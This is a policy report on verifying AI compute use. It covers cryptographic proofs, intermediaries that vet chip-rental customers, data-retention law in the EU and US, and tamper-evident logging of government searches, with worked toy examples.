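A developer could claim that its chips were answering users' questions when they were really training a model. Zero-knowledge proofs of inference could test that claim, because they show that a committed model produced a given answer.

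In September 2026, *Beyond Training* rated zero-knowledge proofs about a training run "requires R&D," a category for techniques that need roughly 5 to 10 more years. It found no such product at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Amazon, and judged that the extra time and computing required are orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable.

The estimate of 5 to 10 years may be too long for mid-sized models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists a result from the company Attestable, which proved 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. A 2024 system proved about 2.6 tokens per second for a model less than half that size, on an older chip. However, Attestable's figure is for one request at a time, while commercial services process many requests together to save money.

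### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that one run stayed below 10^25 operations does not show that the developer had no other runs. To rule that out, the regulator has to account for all the chip time or find some other sign of hidden training. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking whether a data center's work is compartmentalized. It argues that inference is naturally compartmentalized and that frontier training cannot be.

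Proofs of inference could even make hidden training easier. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes an attack in which a provider keeps a model's official size but chooses weights that reduce the work to that of a much smaller model, and the proof is still valid. A developer could use this attack to claim that thousands of chips were serving a large model, while doing the work on a few of them and secretly training on the rest.

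The committed inputs may also be misleading. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish between running a program correctly, giving it true data and writing a program that does what people intended. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, commit to the result as its "starting weights" and then prove that a second run used only 9 × 10^24. The model would have taken 1.8 × 10^25 operations in total, well over the limit. A rule can prevent this by requiring developers to generate starting weights from a public random number, and the proof can show that they did. Misleading data is harder to prevent, because a commitment to mislabeled or invented examples is as valid as one to genuine examples.

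A proof also doesn't show that the rule is sensible. A run of 9 × 10^25 operations is under a limit of 10^26 however dangerous the model is. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore treat proofs as evidence that auditors still have to assess against the law. Someone also has to translate the law into an exact calculation, including which jobs count toward the total. If that translation is wrong, the developer can produce a valid proof that doesn't show compliance with the law.

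## Intermediaries that vet customers and pass on only conclusions

Full cryptographic proofs of large training runs still take too much computation to be practical, and no cryptographic proof can establish whether a customer's declared owner is its real one, so someone has to read the customer's file. An intermediary stands between the provider and the state, examines the full file, and sends the regulator only a short result. Unlike a holder of escrowed names, it has to judge the customer.

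### From the full file to a short result

Suppose a customer passes 10^25 operations. The vetting could work as follows:

1. The provider opens the customer's file to the intermediary, including the contract, ownership records and chip-hours.
2. The intermediary checks who controls the customer, whether the provider added up its use correctly, and whether it has filed the notices the law requires.
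3. It chooses one of three results. "Cleared" means that the customer meets the rules, "refused" that the provider may not serve it, and "needs review" that the file does not settle the matter.
4. It sends the regulator the result, a case number and the date.
5. A refused customer receives the reasons and can appeal. If a case needs review, the regulator sees the part of the file that is in doubt.

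If 300 customers pass the threshold in a year and the intermediary clears 285, the regulator learns details about at most 15. This protection depends on how often the intermediary marks a customer "needs review," so the rule should state what evidence is enough to clear a customer.

### Who could do the vetting

| Body | New copies of the files | Can it add up a customer's use across providers? | Main weakness |
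|---|---|---|---|
| The provider itself | None | No | It loses revenue when it refuses a customer |
| A licensed private auditor | None, if it works at the provider's premises | Only across the providers it audits | The provider usually chooses and pays it |
| An industry clearing house | One central set | Yes | Its owners compete with each other and with some of the customers |
| An independent public body | One central set | Yes | Other agencies may demand its files |

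The main reason to centralize customer information is to catch a training run that a developer has split among several providers. A clearing house needs only customer codes and compute totals to do this, so ownership records can stay with the providers, where auditors can read them. A public body is the better choice to vet a customer when the provider has a financial stake in that customer.

### Data centers that the US government vets in advance

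The US Validated End User (VEU) program lets exporters ship controlled goods to approved foreign companies without a separate license for each sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to foreign data centers with a rule in the Federal Register (2024). Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments decide on each application, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*. They can ask for a list of current and potential customers, security plans and any business ties to sanctioned organizations. The host country's government must also give assurances about how the data center will use the technology.

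An approved data center appears on a public list. The chip seller checks the list and obtains a certificate from the data center about its intended use, but does not need the names of the data center's customers. For the seller, the program therefore acts as an intermediary that vets the data center and passes on only its conclusion.

The government, however, receives far more than a conclusion. Every six months, the data center has to report its stock of controlled chips, when they arrived, how it is using its computing power, and who its current customers are and what each uses it for. Officials can also inspect the records on site. The Federal Register text requires these items "as appropriate" but sets no minimum customer size, so the list could include a company renting eight chips as well as one renting 8,000.

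Approval could require that the data center not provide computing power above set thresholds to entities or countries of concern. An auditor could confirm this twice a year and leave the customer list at the data center for inspectors.

The now-rescinded AI Diffusion Rule divided approved operators into two groups, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. "Universal" operators from the United States and certain allied countries could build data centers almost anywhere under one authorization, while "national" operators needed approval for specified locations.

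### The overseers of SWIFT's payment data

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose network carries payment messages between banks, supplies some of those messages to the US Treasury, which searches them for signs of terrorist financing. The European Union and the United States signed an agreement on these transfers in June 2010. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks whether the Treasury's requests comply with the agreement, according to EDRi's *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review* (2011). SWIFT then sends the messages in bulk, including many from people with no link to terrorism.

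The main protection is that an analyst who wants to search the data must already have evidence giving reason to believe the subject is linked to terrorism or its financing. Independent overseers monitor the searches and can question or block any that are too broad, according to the European Commission (2013).

The overseers limit what analysts look at, but the Treasury already holds the data, so a government willing to break its agreement could evade them without obtaining anything new. An intermediary for compute oversight would protect customers better if it examined the files before the state had them.

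Europol's experience also shows that an intermediary needs enough information to tell when it should refuse a request. In 2011, its data-protection supervisors found that the Treasury's written requests were too general for Europol to judge whether the data was necessary, yet Europol had approved every one. EDRi reports that an EU review team nevertheless concluded that both sides had implemented all the relevant elements of the agreement. An intermediary for compute providers should therefore have the power to demand missing documents and withhold clearance until it gets them.

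### Comparing two lists without showing either

Some checks only require the intermediary to compare two lists. For example, a security agency may have a confidential list of companies under investigation and want to know whether any of them rents chips from a certain provider. Private set intersection lets the agency and the provider find the names on both lists without showing each other the rest.

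In a common version, both sides use the same public method to turn each company's name into a number. Each side then raises the numbers to its own secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. The order of the two powers does not matter, so a company on both lists ends up with the same number. In this small example, the prime is 47, the provider's secret power is 3 and the agency's is 5.

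| Company | Whose list | Starting number | After the owner's power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Provider's | 10 | 13 | 40 |
| Birch | Provider's | 15 | 38 | 30 |
| Cedar | Provider's | 21 | 2 | 32 |
| Cedar | Agency's | 21 | 36 | 32 |
| Dogwood | Agency's | 27 | 42 | 16 |

1. The provider sends 13, 38 and 2.
2. The agency raises them to the fifth power and returns 40, 30 and 32 in the same order. It also sends its own numbers, 36 and 42.
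3. The provider raises 36 and 42 to the third power and gets 32 and 16. Only 32 appears among the numbers the agency returned, in Cedar's place.

The provider now knows that Cedar is on the agency's list and that the list has one other name, but not that the name is Dogwood. The agency learns only that the provider has three customers. With a prime as small as 47, either side could find the other's power by trying every possibility, so real systems use elliptic curves or primes with hundreds of digits.

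The designer has to decide who learns about a match. In the example, the provider learns the name and could warn Cedar. If the two sides swap roles, the agency learns the name instead. If the agency shuffles the numbers before it returns them, the provider learns only how many of its customers are on the list.

A dishonest provider could enter every company in the public LEI register as a customer and discover the agency's whole list. To prevent this, an auditor could sign the provider's real customer list, and the protocol could accept only signed entries. The method also finds only exact matches, so if Cedar rents chips through a new subsidiary, somebody still has to trace the ownership.

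### Screening DNA orders without reading them

Companies that make DNA to order use similar mathematics. They want to refuse orders for parts of dangerous viruses, but a customer's sequence may be a trade secret, and a complete list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker.

SecureDNA, a free screening service run by a Swiss foundation, hides both the customer's order and the list of dangerous sequences. The manufacturer's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters long, and turns each into a code with an oblivious pseudorandom function. Compute providers could use the same method to create shared pseudonyms. Several servers each hold a share of the key, and none sees the sequence. The software then sends the codes to a database, which stores the dangerous sequences as codes made with the same key. The database reports any matches to the manufacturer,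 which can ask the customer for an explanation. A laboratory with permission to work on a listed virus can present a digital certificate instead. SecureDNA's developers tested the system on 67 million base pairs of DNA from manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China.

Screening works well for DNA because the order itself contains the dangerous sequence, whereas a compute provider's customer list does not show what each company is training. Blind matching can replace a check against a list of names, but an intermediary therefore still has to judge whether a customer meets the rules.

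### How an intermediary can fail

An auditor that depends on a provider for its income has a reason to clear that provider's customers. Pollution audits in Gujarat, India, had the same conflict of interest because factories chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in a two-year experiment published in 2013. Some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors, who earned a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that other inspectors would repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment introduced the changes together, so it does not show how much each contributed, but a compute regulator could adopt all of them.

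The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on AI developers, goes less far. It would prohibit developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result of the annual audit, and developers and auditors could not have a financial interest in each other. But the developer would still choose the auditor, so an auditor that was too strict could lose the next contract.

According to the European Commission (2012), the full-time auditor of the SWIFT program works for SWIFT, which supplies the data that the government searches. SWIFT therefore has a commercial reason to want strict controls. Customer vetting, by contrast, would have the usual conflict of interest, because the provider would be paying for a check on its own business.

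An intermediary that serves every large provider would accumulate a valuable collection of ownership records and usage histories. It can avoid this by reading the files at the provider's premises and keeping only the results. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require their annual auditors to review documents on site and bar them from copying or removing any. But it would require the separate organizations that verify the largest developers' safety measures to keep their supporting materials for at least five years, which would create the kind of collection that on-site review avoids.

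If the intermediary keeps no files, the regulator needs another way to check its conclusions. The intermediary could record a commitment to each file it examines, so that the provider cannot change the file unnoticed, and the regulator could then re-examine a random sample. With 285 clearances a year, a sample of 30 would include at least one error about 96 percent of the time if a tenth of the clearances were wrong. But it would miss a single bribed clearance about nine times in ten. The regulator should therefore always re-examine the largest customers and sometimes submit an invented customer with a hidden defect.

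Re-examination requires records from the time of the decision. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the FRONTIER Act lacks such records and truly independent verification, so oversight would begin too late. Compute providers have an advantage because they create billing records while the work is running. Somebody also has to use the records. The European Commission reported that the EU and US teams that reviewed the SWIFT arrangement in 2012 interviewed the overseers and the auditor but did not check the system against its log files.

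Liability is harder to settle. If an intermediary has to pay for all the harm caused by a model whose developer it cleared, it will mark most cases "needs review," and the regulator will end up with the files. But an intermediary that never has to pay has less reason to be careful. The FRONTIER Act would make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. It relies on the threat of losing the license, for example when a verifier fails to notice inadequate safeguards. For customer vetting, the law could take a middle course and make the intermediary liable for negligence up to a fixed, insured amount. It could also protect a provider that relied on a clearance in good faith, which would reduce the pressure on providers to collect extra documents themselves.

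### The White House deadline and the bills in Congress

None of the current American plans for outside AI auditors would create this kind of intermediary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors would examine the companies' own models, not the customers who rent their chips. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest compute providers, are not among the six companies.

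The FRONTIER Act would create independent verification organizations, private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department. A developer would have to hire one only if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A compute provider that trains no such model would have no duties under the bill.

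These organizations would also give the government much more than a conclusion. At least every six months, they would send it a detailed assessment of the developer's safeguards and weaknesses, and officials could request the supporting materials. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could also order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings. That power would be useful for overseeing customer vetting too.

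A future law could use the bill's licensing system for bodies that vet compute customers. Their work would in some ways be easier than assessing AI systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is very difficult to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Checking chip-hours and ownership is closer to ordinary accounting. The bill would stop states from imposing new auditing duties on AI developers, but this restriction does not appear to cover state rules for compute providers.

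The House has not voted on the proposal. LegiScan's bill tracker, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed it as pending in committee in September. An earlier discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also included audits by independent verification organizations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

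## How long to keep the records

A regulator can re-examine an intermediary's decision, or add up a customer's jobs over a year, only if the records still exist. The amount of data a provider holds depends on how long it keeps records as well as on what it collects each month. A provider that keeps job records for five years can hold 20 times as many as one that collects the same data but deletes it after three months. All of those records could be stolen in a break-in, or used by a government for a new purpose.

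### Four ways to set the term

| Option | What the provider still has after a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the records of every customer below the threshold | Nothing about most customers | Use in one period no longer counts toward the next |
| Keep only totals | One figure per customer per month | Nobody can tell what the computing was for |
| Keep full files for a fixed term | Every job, login and payment | Exposes all customers in order to find a few |
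| Preserve on request | The files that an official asked for in time | No help if suspicion arises after deletion |

Deleting all records of use below the threshold protects customers best but makes the threshold easy to avoid. If the provider cleared its records every quarter, a customer could use 9 × 10^24 operations in one quarter and 9 × 10^24 in the next, and its recorded total would never cross 10^25.

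Totals solve this problem, but the provider needs a separate total for each customer for each month. When the look-back window moves forward by a month, the provider has to subtract the oldest month's use, which it can't work out from a single running total.

Under preservation on request, or "quick freeze," a provider deletes records on its normal schedule unless an official asks it to set aside one customer's records. American officials seeking a court order can already require online services to preserve a customer's records for 90 days, renewable for another 90. European limits range from 60 days in Slovenia to 12 months in Austria, according to *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, by European Parliament researchers Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026).

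Quick freeze works when suspicion arises early. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite figures from 2011 showing that about 90 percent of the communications data that police requested was no more than six months old, and about 70 percent was no more than three. Requests about AI training would probably concern older records. If a developer trains a model for 100 days and tests it for another 90, the first job records are more than six months old when the model is released.

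### What the EU's top court has allowed

The most developed law on retention periods comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). For more than a decade, the court has ruled on laws that require phone and internet companies to keep traffic and location data. These data show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court annulled a 2006 directive that required companies to keep such data on all their users for between six months and two years. It found that general and indiscriminate retention interfered disproportionately with privacy and data protection, as González Vidal and Mildebrath (2026) explain in *Towards new EU data retention rules*. The judges also objected that the directive set the same range of retention periods for all kinds of data, required no independent review before officials got access,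 and did not ensure that companies destroyed the data when the period ended.

In *Tele2 and Watson* (2016), the Court considered similar duties that Sweden and the United Kingdom had kept in their national laws. It held that a country may not require general retention to fight crime, but may require targeted retention to fight serious crime if it limits the kinds of data, the people affected and the retention period to what is strictly necessary. A court or independent body must approve access beforehand, except in urgent cases. Officials must also notify the people concerned once notification no longer endangers the investigation.

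***La Quadrature du Net* (2020).** The Court now allowed broader retention for more important aims. Governments may order general retention of traffic and location data for a limited time when they face a genuine, present or foreseeable threat to national security. To fight serious crime, they may require targeted retention or have companies keep the IP addresses from which all users connect. To fight any crime, they may have companies keep names and other basic identity data, which reveal less. The Court also accepted quick freeze orders.

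The national-security exception has turned out to be broad. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite one scholar who says that French prosecutors have affirmed a national-security threat continuously since 1994. Berthélémy and Lund (2026) write in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention* that general retention has become permanent in practice in France and Denmark. They work for the digital-rights groups EDRi and IT-Pol Denmark, which oppose mass retention.

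Germany had tried to comply by shortening the terms to four weeks for location data and ten weeks for other traffic data, but in *SpaceNet* (2022) the Court still found the retention general and indiscriminate. Even a few weeks of such data can allow precise conclusions about someone's private life, so a short term cannot make up for collecting revealing data about everyone.

***La Quadrature du Net II* (2024).** A French agency collected the IP addresses of people suspected of sharing copyrighted works and asked internet companies for the names behind them. Although copyright infringement did not count as serious crime, the Court allowed general retention of IP addresses to fight ordinary offenses, provided the law requires a "watertight" separation between the addresses and other data. The agency could usually obtain a name without a judge, but it needed independent approval before combining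 data in a way that could reveal details of a person's private life. The full court decided the case, which happens only in matters of exceptional importance, according to EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025).

These rulings contain five tests: whether the law's aim is serious enough, whether it targets particular people or data, whether each record and retention period is strictly necessary, whether someone independent reviews access, and whether companies keep different kinds of data apart. A law must pass all five. The Court treats keeping data and looking at it as two separate interferences, so strict access rules cannot justify keeping too much data.

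### The pending case and the Commission's plans

The Court may soon give separation more weight. In September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, proposed extending the 2024 reasoning to all traffic and location data. A law could then require general retention if companies kept the categories apart and could not combine them at any time during the retention period, according to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). He still found the Belgian law incompatible with EU law, partly because it does not require this separation and sometimes lets companies decide what to keep and whether to extend the retention period. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

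Berthélémy and Lund object that his approach would weaken the protection the Court has built up since 2014. They also report his practical concern that if companies keep a separate dataset for each official purpose, the extra copies increase the risk of a breach or misuse. This concern applies to compute records too, so separation works best when a provider splits a single set of records by type, with names in one place and usage in another, instead of copying everything for each agency.

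The European Commission wants to replace the annulled directive but has fallen behind schedule. It had planned to finish an impact assessment in the first quarter of 2026 and possibly propose a law by the end of June. In July, González Vidal and Mildebrath reported that the Commission had not published the assessment and that reservations from at least one influential member state had made a proposal less certain. Justice ministers discussed the plans in Dublin on July 16 and 17, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Justice's *Rita Tamašunienė*. Ireland's minister said the Council would move forward once the Commission published the assessment and a proposal, according to Cork Safety Alerts' *Minister O'Callaghan Advances EU Talks on Data Retention*.

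Most EU governments favor a retention period of about a year. The new law could apply to some compute providers, because governments also want it to cover cloud storage, according to TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* (2025). Microsoft has suggested that companies serving other businesses may need exemptions where the duties would be disproportionate.

### Which tests suit compute records

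The existing rulings do not directly govern chip rental, because they interpret a directive on electronic communications, and a company that rents out chips does not carry messages between people.

A larger difference is whom the data describes. The Court objected to general retention because people who feel watched may speak less freely, and because phone and internet records reveal nearly everyone's movements, habits and social contacts. A manufacturer's monthly chip-hours reveal none of these. Companies also have a weaker claim to data protection. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), the Court held that a company can invoke the EU's fundamental right to data protection only insofar as its official name identifies an individual. Companies can still rely on the protection of trade secrets and the freedom to conduct a business.

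The ban on general retention would therefore probably not cover a monthly total for every corporate customer. Like the basic identity data in the 2020 ruling, these totals reveal little about anyone's private life. But the reasoning in *SpaceNet* applies well to login records, because ten weeks of logins are enough to establish an engineer's routine. The GDPR also forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires.

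Targeting record retention is much easier for compute than for communications. Police cannot know in advance whose phone records they will need, and Estonia has called the Court's targeted alternatives impractical. Belgium used objective criteria to choose the areas where records are kept, but Berthélémy and Lund argue that these areas cover almost the entire country. A compute provider can keep more records on customers that use more computing, which is an objective measure it already has.

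Strict necessity also makes sense as a test for company data, as long as the rule applies the test to each field. The regulator may need a total from 14 months ago but not the login address from the same day. Independent review matters most when officials want to open a detailed file. A judge would have little to decide about a total that the law already requires the provider to report.

The test of a serious aim is the hardest to apply to AI compute. The Court has ranked national security, serious crime and ordinary crime, but has not said where overseeing AI training falls in that ranking. A government could classify it as national security and claim the widest powers, as France has done with communications data. A compute rule would be safer if it limited the records to one stated purpose, even if the Court might permit others.

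### Retention terms in US rules

The 2024 US proposal would have required providers to keep a foreign customer's identity records for two years after the customer last used the account or closed it. If the account stayed open for ten years, some records could have been kept for twelve. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that many early commenters supported retention duties across a broad range of cloud services.

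US export-control regulations set a longer term, requiring companies to keep records of a controlled transaction for five years after the latest of several events, including the export, any known re-export or diversion, and the end of the transaction. If an agency has asked for a record, the company needs that agency's written permission to destroy it, even after the five years. The November 2026 rule on remote access is part of the same regulations, so the five-year requirement probably applies to the evidence an operator gathers about a customer's owners. For a three-year chip lease, the operator could have to keep that evidence for eight years.

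Five years is reasonable for proof that a sale was legal, because the government generally has five years to bring a case. But both US terms are minimums, and neither sets a date by which the provider must delete the records. A rule meant to minimize data also needs that deadline.

### A schedule with 18 monthly totals

Suppose a provider keeps each customer's monthly total for 18 months, long enough to catch a run that a developer has stretched over more than a year. It keeps the details of individual jobs only until the customer can no longer dispute the bill. If it sends invoices on the first of the following month and allows 60 days for complaints, it deletes the details of March's jobs on May 31, except for any still in dispute.

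Take a developer that trains a model on 4,000 H100s for 70 days, from March 11 to May 19. At 40 percent of peak speed, its monthly totals are:

| Month | Days of training | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| March | 21 | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| April | 30 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| May | 19 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Total | 70 | 9.7 × 10^24 |

The developer then runs small experiments that use 10^23 operations a month. In September these push its total past 10^25, and the provider reports it. Keeping full logs would have led to the same report but exposed much more information.

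| Question | Monthly totals | Full logs for 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Did the customer cross the threshold? | Yes | Yes |
| When did the large run start and end? | The month, sometimes the day | The minute |
| How many chips did it use? | An average | The exact number for each job |
| Was it one large run or many small jobs? | Unknown | Usually clear |
| Which experiments came before it? | Unknown | Their number, size and order |
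| Who started the jobs, and from where? | Unknown | Account names and login addresses |

Monthly totals are still fairly revealing. April's figure works out to 4,000 chips running all month. A rival that obtained the totals and assumed the number of chips stayed the same could date the start of training to March 11. Quarterly totals would hide this better, because 4,000 chips for 70 days and 3,000 for 93 days could produce the same two figures. But the provider would have to drop a whole quarter at a time, so the look-back window would sometimes stretch to 21 months.

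The schedule's main drawback is that the details of the spring training run are gone by September. The provider can then confirm how much computing the developer used, but not whether the developer used it in a single run. A lower trigger would fix this. Once a customer passes 5 × 10^24 operations, the provider would stop deleting that customer's job details until the customer's total fell back below that level. The developer in the example passes it on April 16, when the details from March still exist. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer has to spend about $7 million within 18 months to reach that level, so the exception would affect few customers.

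The lower trigger would work less well for slow runs. A developer that started using 760 H100s on January 1 would not reach it until July 9. By then the provider would have deleted the details from January to April, so the regulator would have to ask the developer for its own records.

Far less data would be at risk for everyone else. A customer running 200 jobs a month would have at most about 600 job records on file, compared with 3,600 under an 18-month rule for full logs and 12,000 under a five-year rule.

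Deletion also has to cover the backups. The provider can encrypt each month's job details with a separate key and destroy that key on the deletion date, which makes all the copies unreadable at once. It would first have to re-encrypt any records it still needs for a dispute or an investigation.

Invoices will outlast the schedule because tax law requires companies to keep them. In Germany, the period is eight years. Invoices show roughly how much computing a customer bought, so the rule should bar officials from using old ones to rebuild totals that the provider has deleted. The regulator should also delete its copies of the records by a set date, such as the day it closes the case. Otherwise, the provider's deletions will do little to protect the customers that the provider has reported.

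## Logging and auditing government searches of the records

Deleting old records prevents their misuse, but officials could still misuse the records that remain, and the customer might never find out. A search log records each time an official looks at the data, so an auditor can later check whether the search was lawful.

### What each entry should record

Suppose an official suspects that a customer has not declared a large training run. The log entry for the search could look like this:

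| Field | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The official, and the lawyer who approved the search | Whether both had the authority |
| When | Approval on June 2, search on June 3 | Whether approval came first |
| For what | Monthly totals for customer 7041, January to May | Whether the request was broader than the suspicion |
| On what ground | Use passed 10^25 operations in May; no declaration on file | Whether this was true at the time |
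| What came back | Five monthly totals for one customer | Whether the official received more than requested |

The last field of each log entry should give only the kind and number of records, because a log that included their contents would be a second copy of the data. Even without the contents, the log is sensitive because it lists companies under suspicion. The agency can hold the log, but at least one outside body, such as a court or an inspector general, should be able to read it. Customers should see the entries about themselves once an investigation is over.

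The public needs yearly figures on searches, violations and the number of customers affected, because a count of court orders alone can be misleading. In 2025, three US orders for business records, aimed at three targets, brought in 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies.

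### Making a deletion visible

An official who misused the data might later delete the log entry for that search. A tamper-evident log can reveal the deletion because the software hashes each entry together with the previous entry's hash, and the agency regularly sends the latest hash to an outside body.

In a small example, each entry is a three-digit number. Its hash is calculated by multiplying the previous hash by 37, adding the entry and keeping the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

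| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 412 | 0 × 37 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 268 | 412 × 37 + 268 = 15,512 | 512 |
| 905 | 512 × 37 + 905 = 19,849 | 849 |

The agency sends 849 to a court. If someone later deletes the second entry, the third entry directly follows the first, and its hash becomes the last three digits of 412 × 37 + 905 = 16,149, which are 149. An auditor who recalculates the hashes will find that 149 does not match the court's 849. The court does not need to read any entries for this.

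With such a simple formula, the culprit could change 905 to 605 and get 849 again. Real hash functions make it infeasible to find a replacement that gives the same result.

A mismatch proves that someone changed the log but doesn't show which entry they changed. If the agency sends a hash every day, the auditor can narrow the change down to one day. Someone could still remove an entry before the agency sends the next hash. To prevent this, the database could withhold the results of a search until the outside body confirms that it has received the new hash.

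### Letting the public check secret orders

The public cannot read a log of secret investigations. American courts have this problem with electronic surveillance, because judges often seal the orders and forbid companies to tell the users concerned. One judge proposed publishing some basic facts about each case on a cover sheet. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a cryptographic system for the same purpose. Applied to compute records, it could work as follows:

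1. A judge allows the regulator to obtain five monthly totals for one customer, and publishes a commitment to the order.
2. The regulator publishes a commitment to its request, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request names the same customer and no additional months.
3. The provider publishes a commitment to the data it handed over, with a proof that the data fits the request.
4. At the end of the year, the courts jointly calculate statistics without showing one another their own figures.

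Anyone can check the proofs without learning the customer's name. A regulator that asked for twelve months of data under an order for five months could not produce a valid proof.

The fourth step uses secure multiparty computation. For example, if three courts issued 4, 7 and 2 orders, each court splits its number into three parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the other two courts.

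| | Part for court A | Part for court B | Part for court C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court A's orders | 9 | −8 | 3 | 4 |
| Court B's orders | −2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Court C's orders | 6 | 1 | −5 | 2 |
| Sum of the parts received | 13 | −2 | 2 | 13 |

Each court publishes only the sum in its own column, and the three sums add up to the correct total of 13. Real systems choose the parts at random from a very large range, so a single part reveals nothing.

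Frankle and colleagues showed that their system runs efficiently at the scale of the federal courts and that its designers can adjust how much each proof reveals. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge quoted by MIT CSAIL (2018), called the system a proof of concept and hoped that court administrators would adopt the idea.

A public log can also help someone challenge a decision. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) analyzes a protocol in which the person affected signs a commitment to the information they submit. If the authority later claims to have received something else, a newspaper or an oversight body can check the claim against the log. A developer could protect its declaration of a training run in the same way.

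These proofs show that a request matched an order, but not that the judge had good reason to issue it. They also cannot reveal a request that nobody logged, such as one made by telephone that both the official and the provider keep secret.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

The FBI's experience shows what requiring written reasons for searches and auditing them can achieve. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The data includes messages to and from Americans, and the FBI can search the share it receives by an American's name, telephone number or email address.

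In 2018, the court that annually approves the program's rules found that the FBI kept inadequate records of the reasons for these searches. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) already required written reasons, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). A higher court upheld the lower court's decision because the FBI had not met the law's record-keeping requirements, according to Lawfare.

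From 2019, FBI staff had to give a reason before they could see a search's results, but they could pick one from a drop-down list. In 2020 and 2021, staff still searched, without proper grounds, for people arrested during protests, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They ran the donors' names in batches, which lets one reason cover many names. A log should therefore count each person or company searched for, and require a reason that applies to each.

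In 2021, the court questioned whether picking a reason from a list counted as a written statement of facts. That fall, the FBI began requiring staff to explain each search in their own words. A 2024 law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days.

| Year | Reported searches for Americans | Main change |
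|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | From the summer, staff had to choose to include Section 702 data |
| 2022 | About 200,000, or 119,383 without repeats | Reasons in staff members' own words, for the first full year |
| 2023 | 57,094 without repeats | A lawyer's approval for every batch, from the fall |
| 2024 | 5,518 without repeats | Advance approval and audits, from April |
| 2025 | 7,413 without repeats | None |

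The figures come from ODNI, Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* and an official fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026).

Better records explain only part of the decline in the FBI's count of Section 702 searches. Until mid-2021, the FBI's software searched Section 702 data by default, so staff often searched it without meaning to. The FBI also stopped counting repeated searches for the same name or number.

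The evidence for advance approval and full audits is stronger, though it covers a short period. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that most violations in the first year under the 2024 law were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. The office relied on Justice Department reviewers to judge individual searches and warned that one year was too short to show a lasting improvement. According to the official fact sheet, 98.9 percent of the reviewed searches complied with the rules. At that rate, about 80 of the 7,413 searches in 2025 would have broken the rules.

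Some FBI employees told the inspector general that the controls also caused "audit fatigue", which made colleagues reluctant to search at all, and some feared that the bureau would miss threats. A compute regulator would probably search far less often, so a lawyer could review every request without much delay.

### Searches that escaped the log

The reported totals for 2024 and 2025 are incomplete. In August 2024, the Justice Department learned that FBI staff were using a filter that let them open a foreign target's messages, choose a person from a list of the target's contacts and read that person's communications. The FBI had not treated this as a search, so staff probably recorded no reasons and obtained no approval, and nobody audited what they did. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, but the department lacks the historical data to check the earlier searches.

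A hash chain would not have exposed this problem, because it protects only existing entries. The rule should define a search as any action that selects or displays records about a particular customer, including filtering and sorting. The database could then block access to any record until the software had created a log entry.

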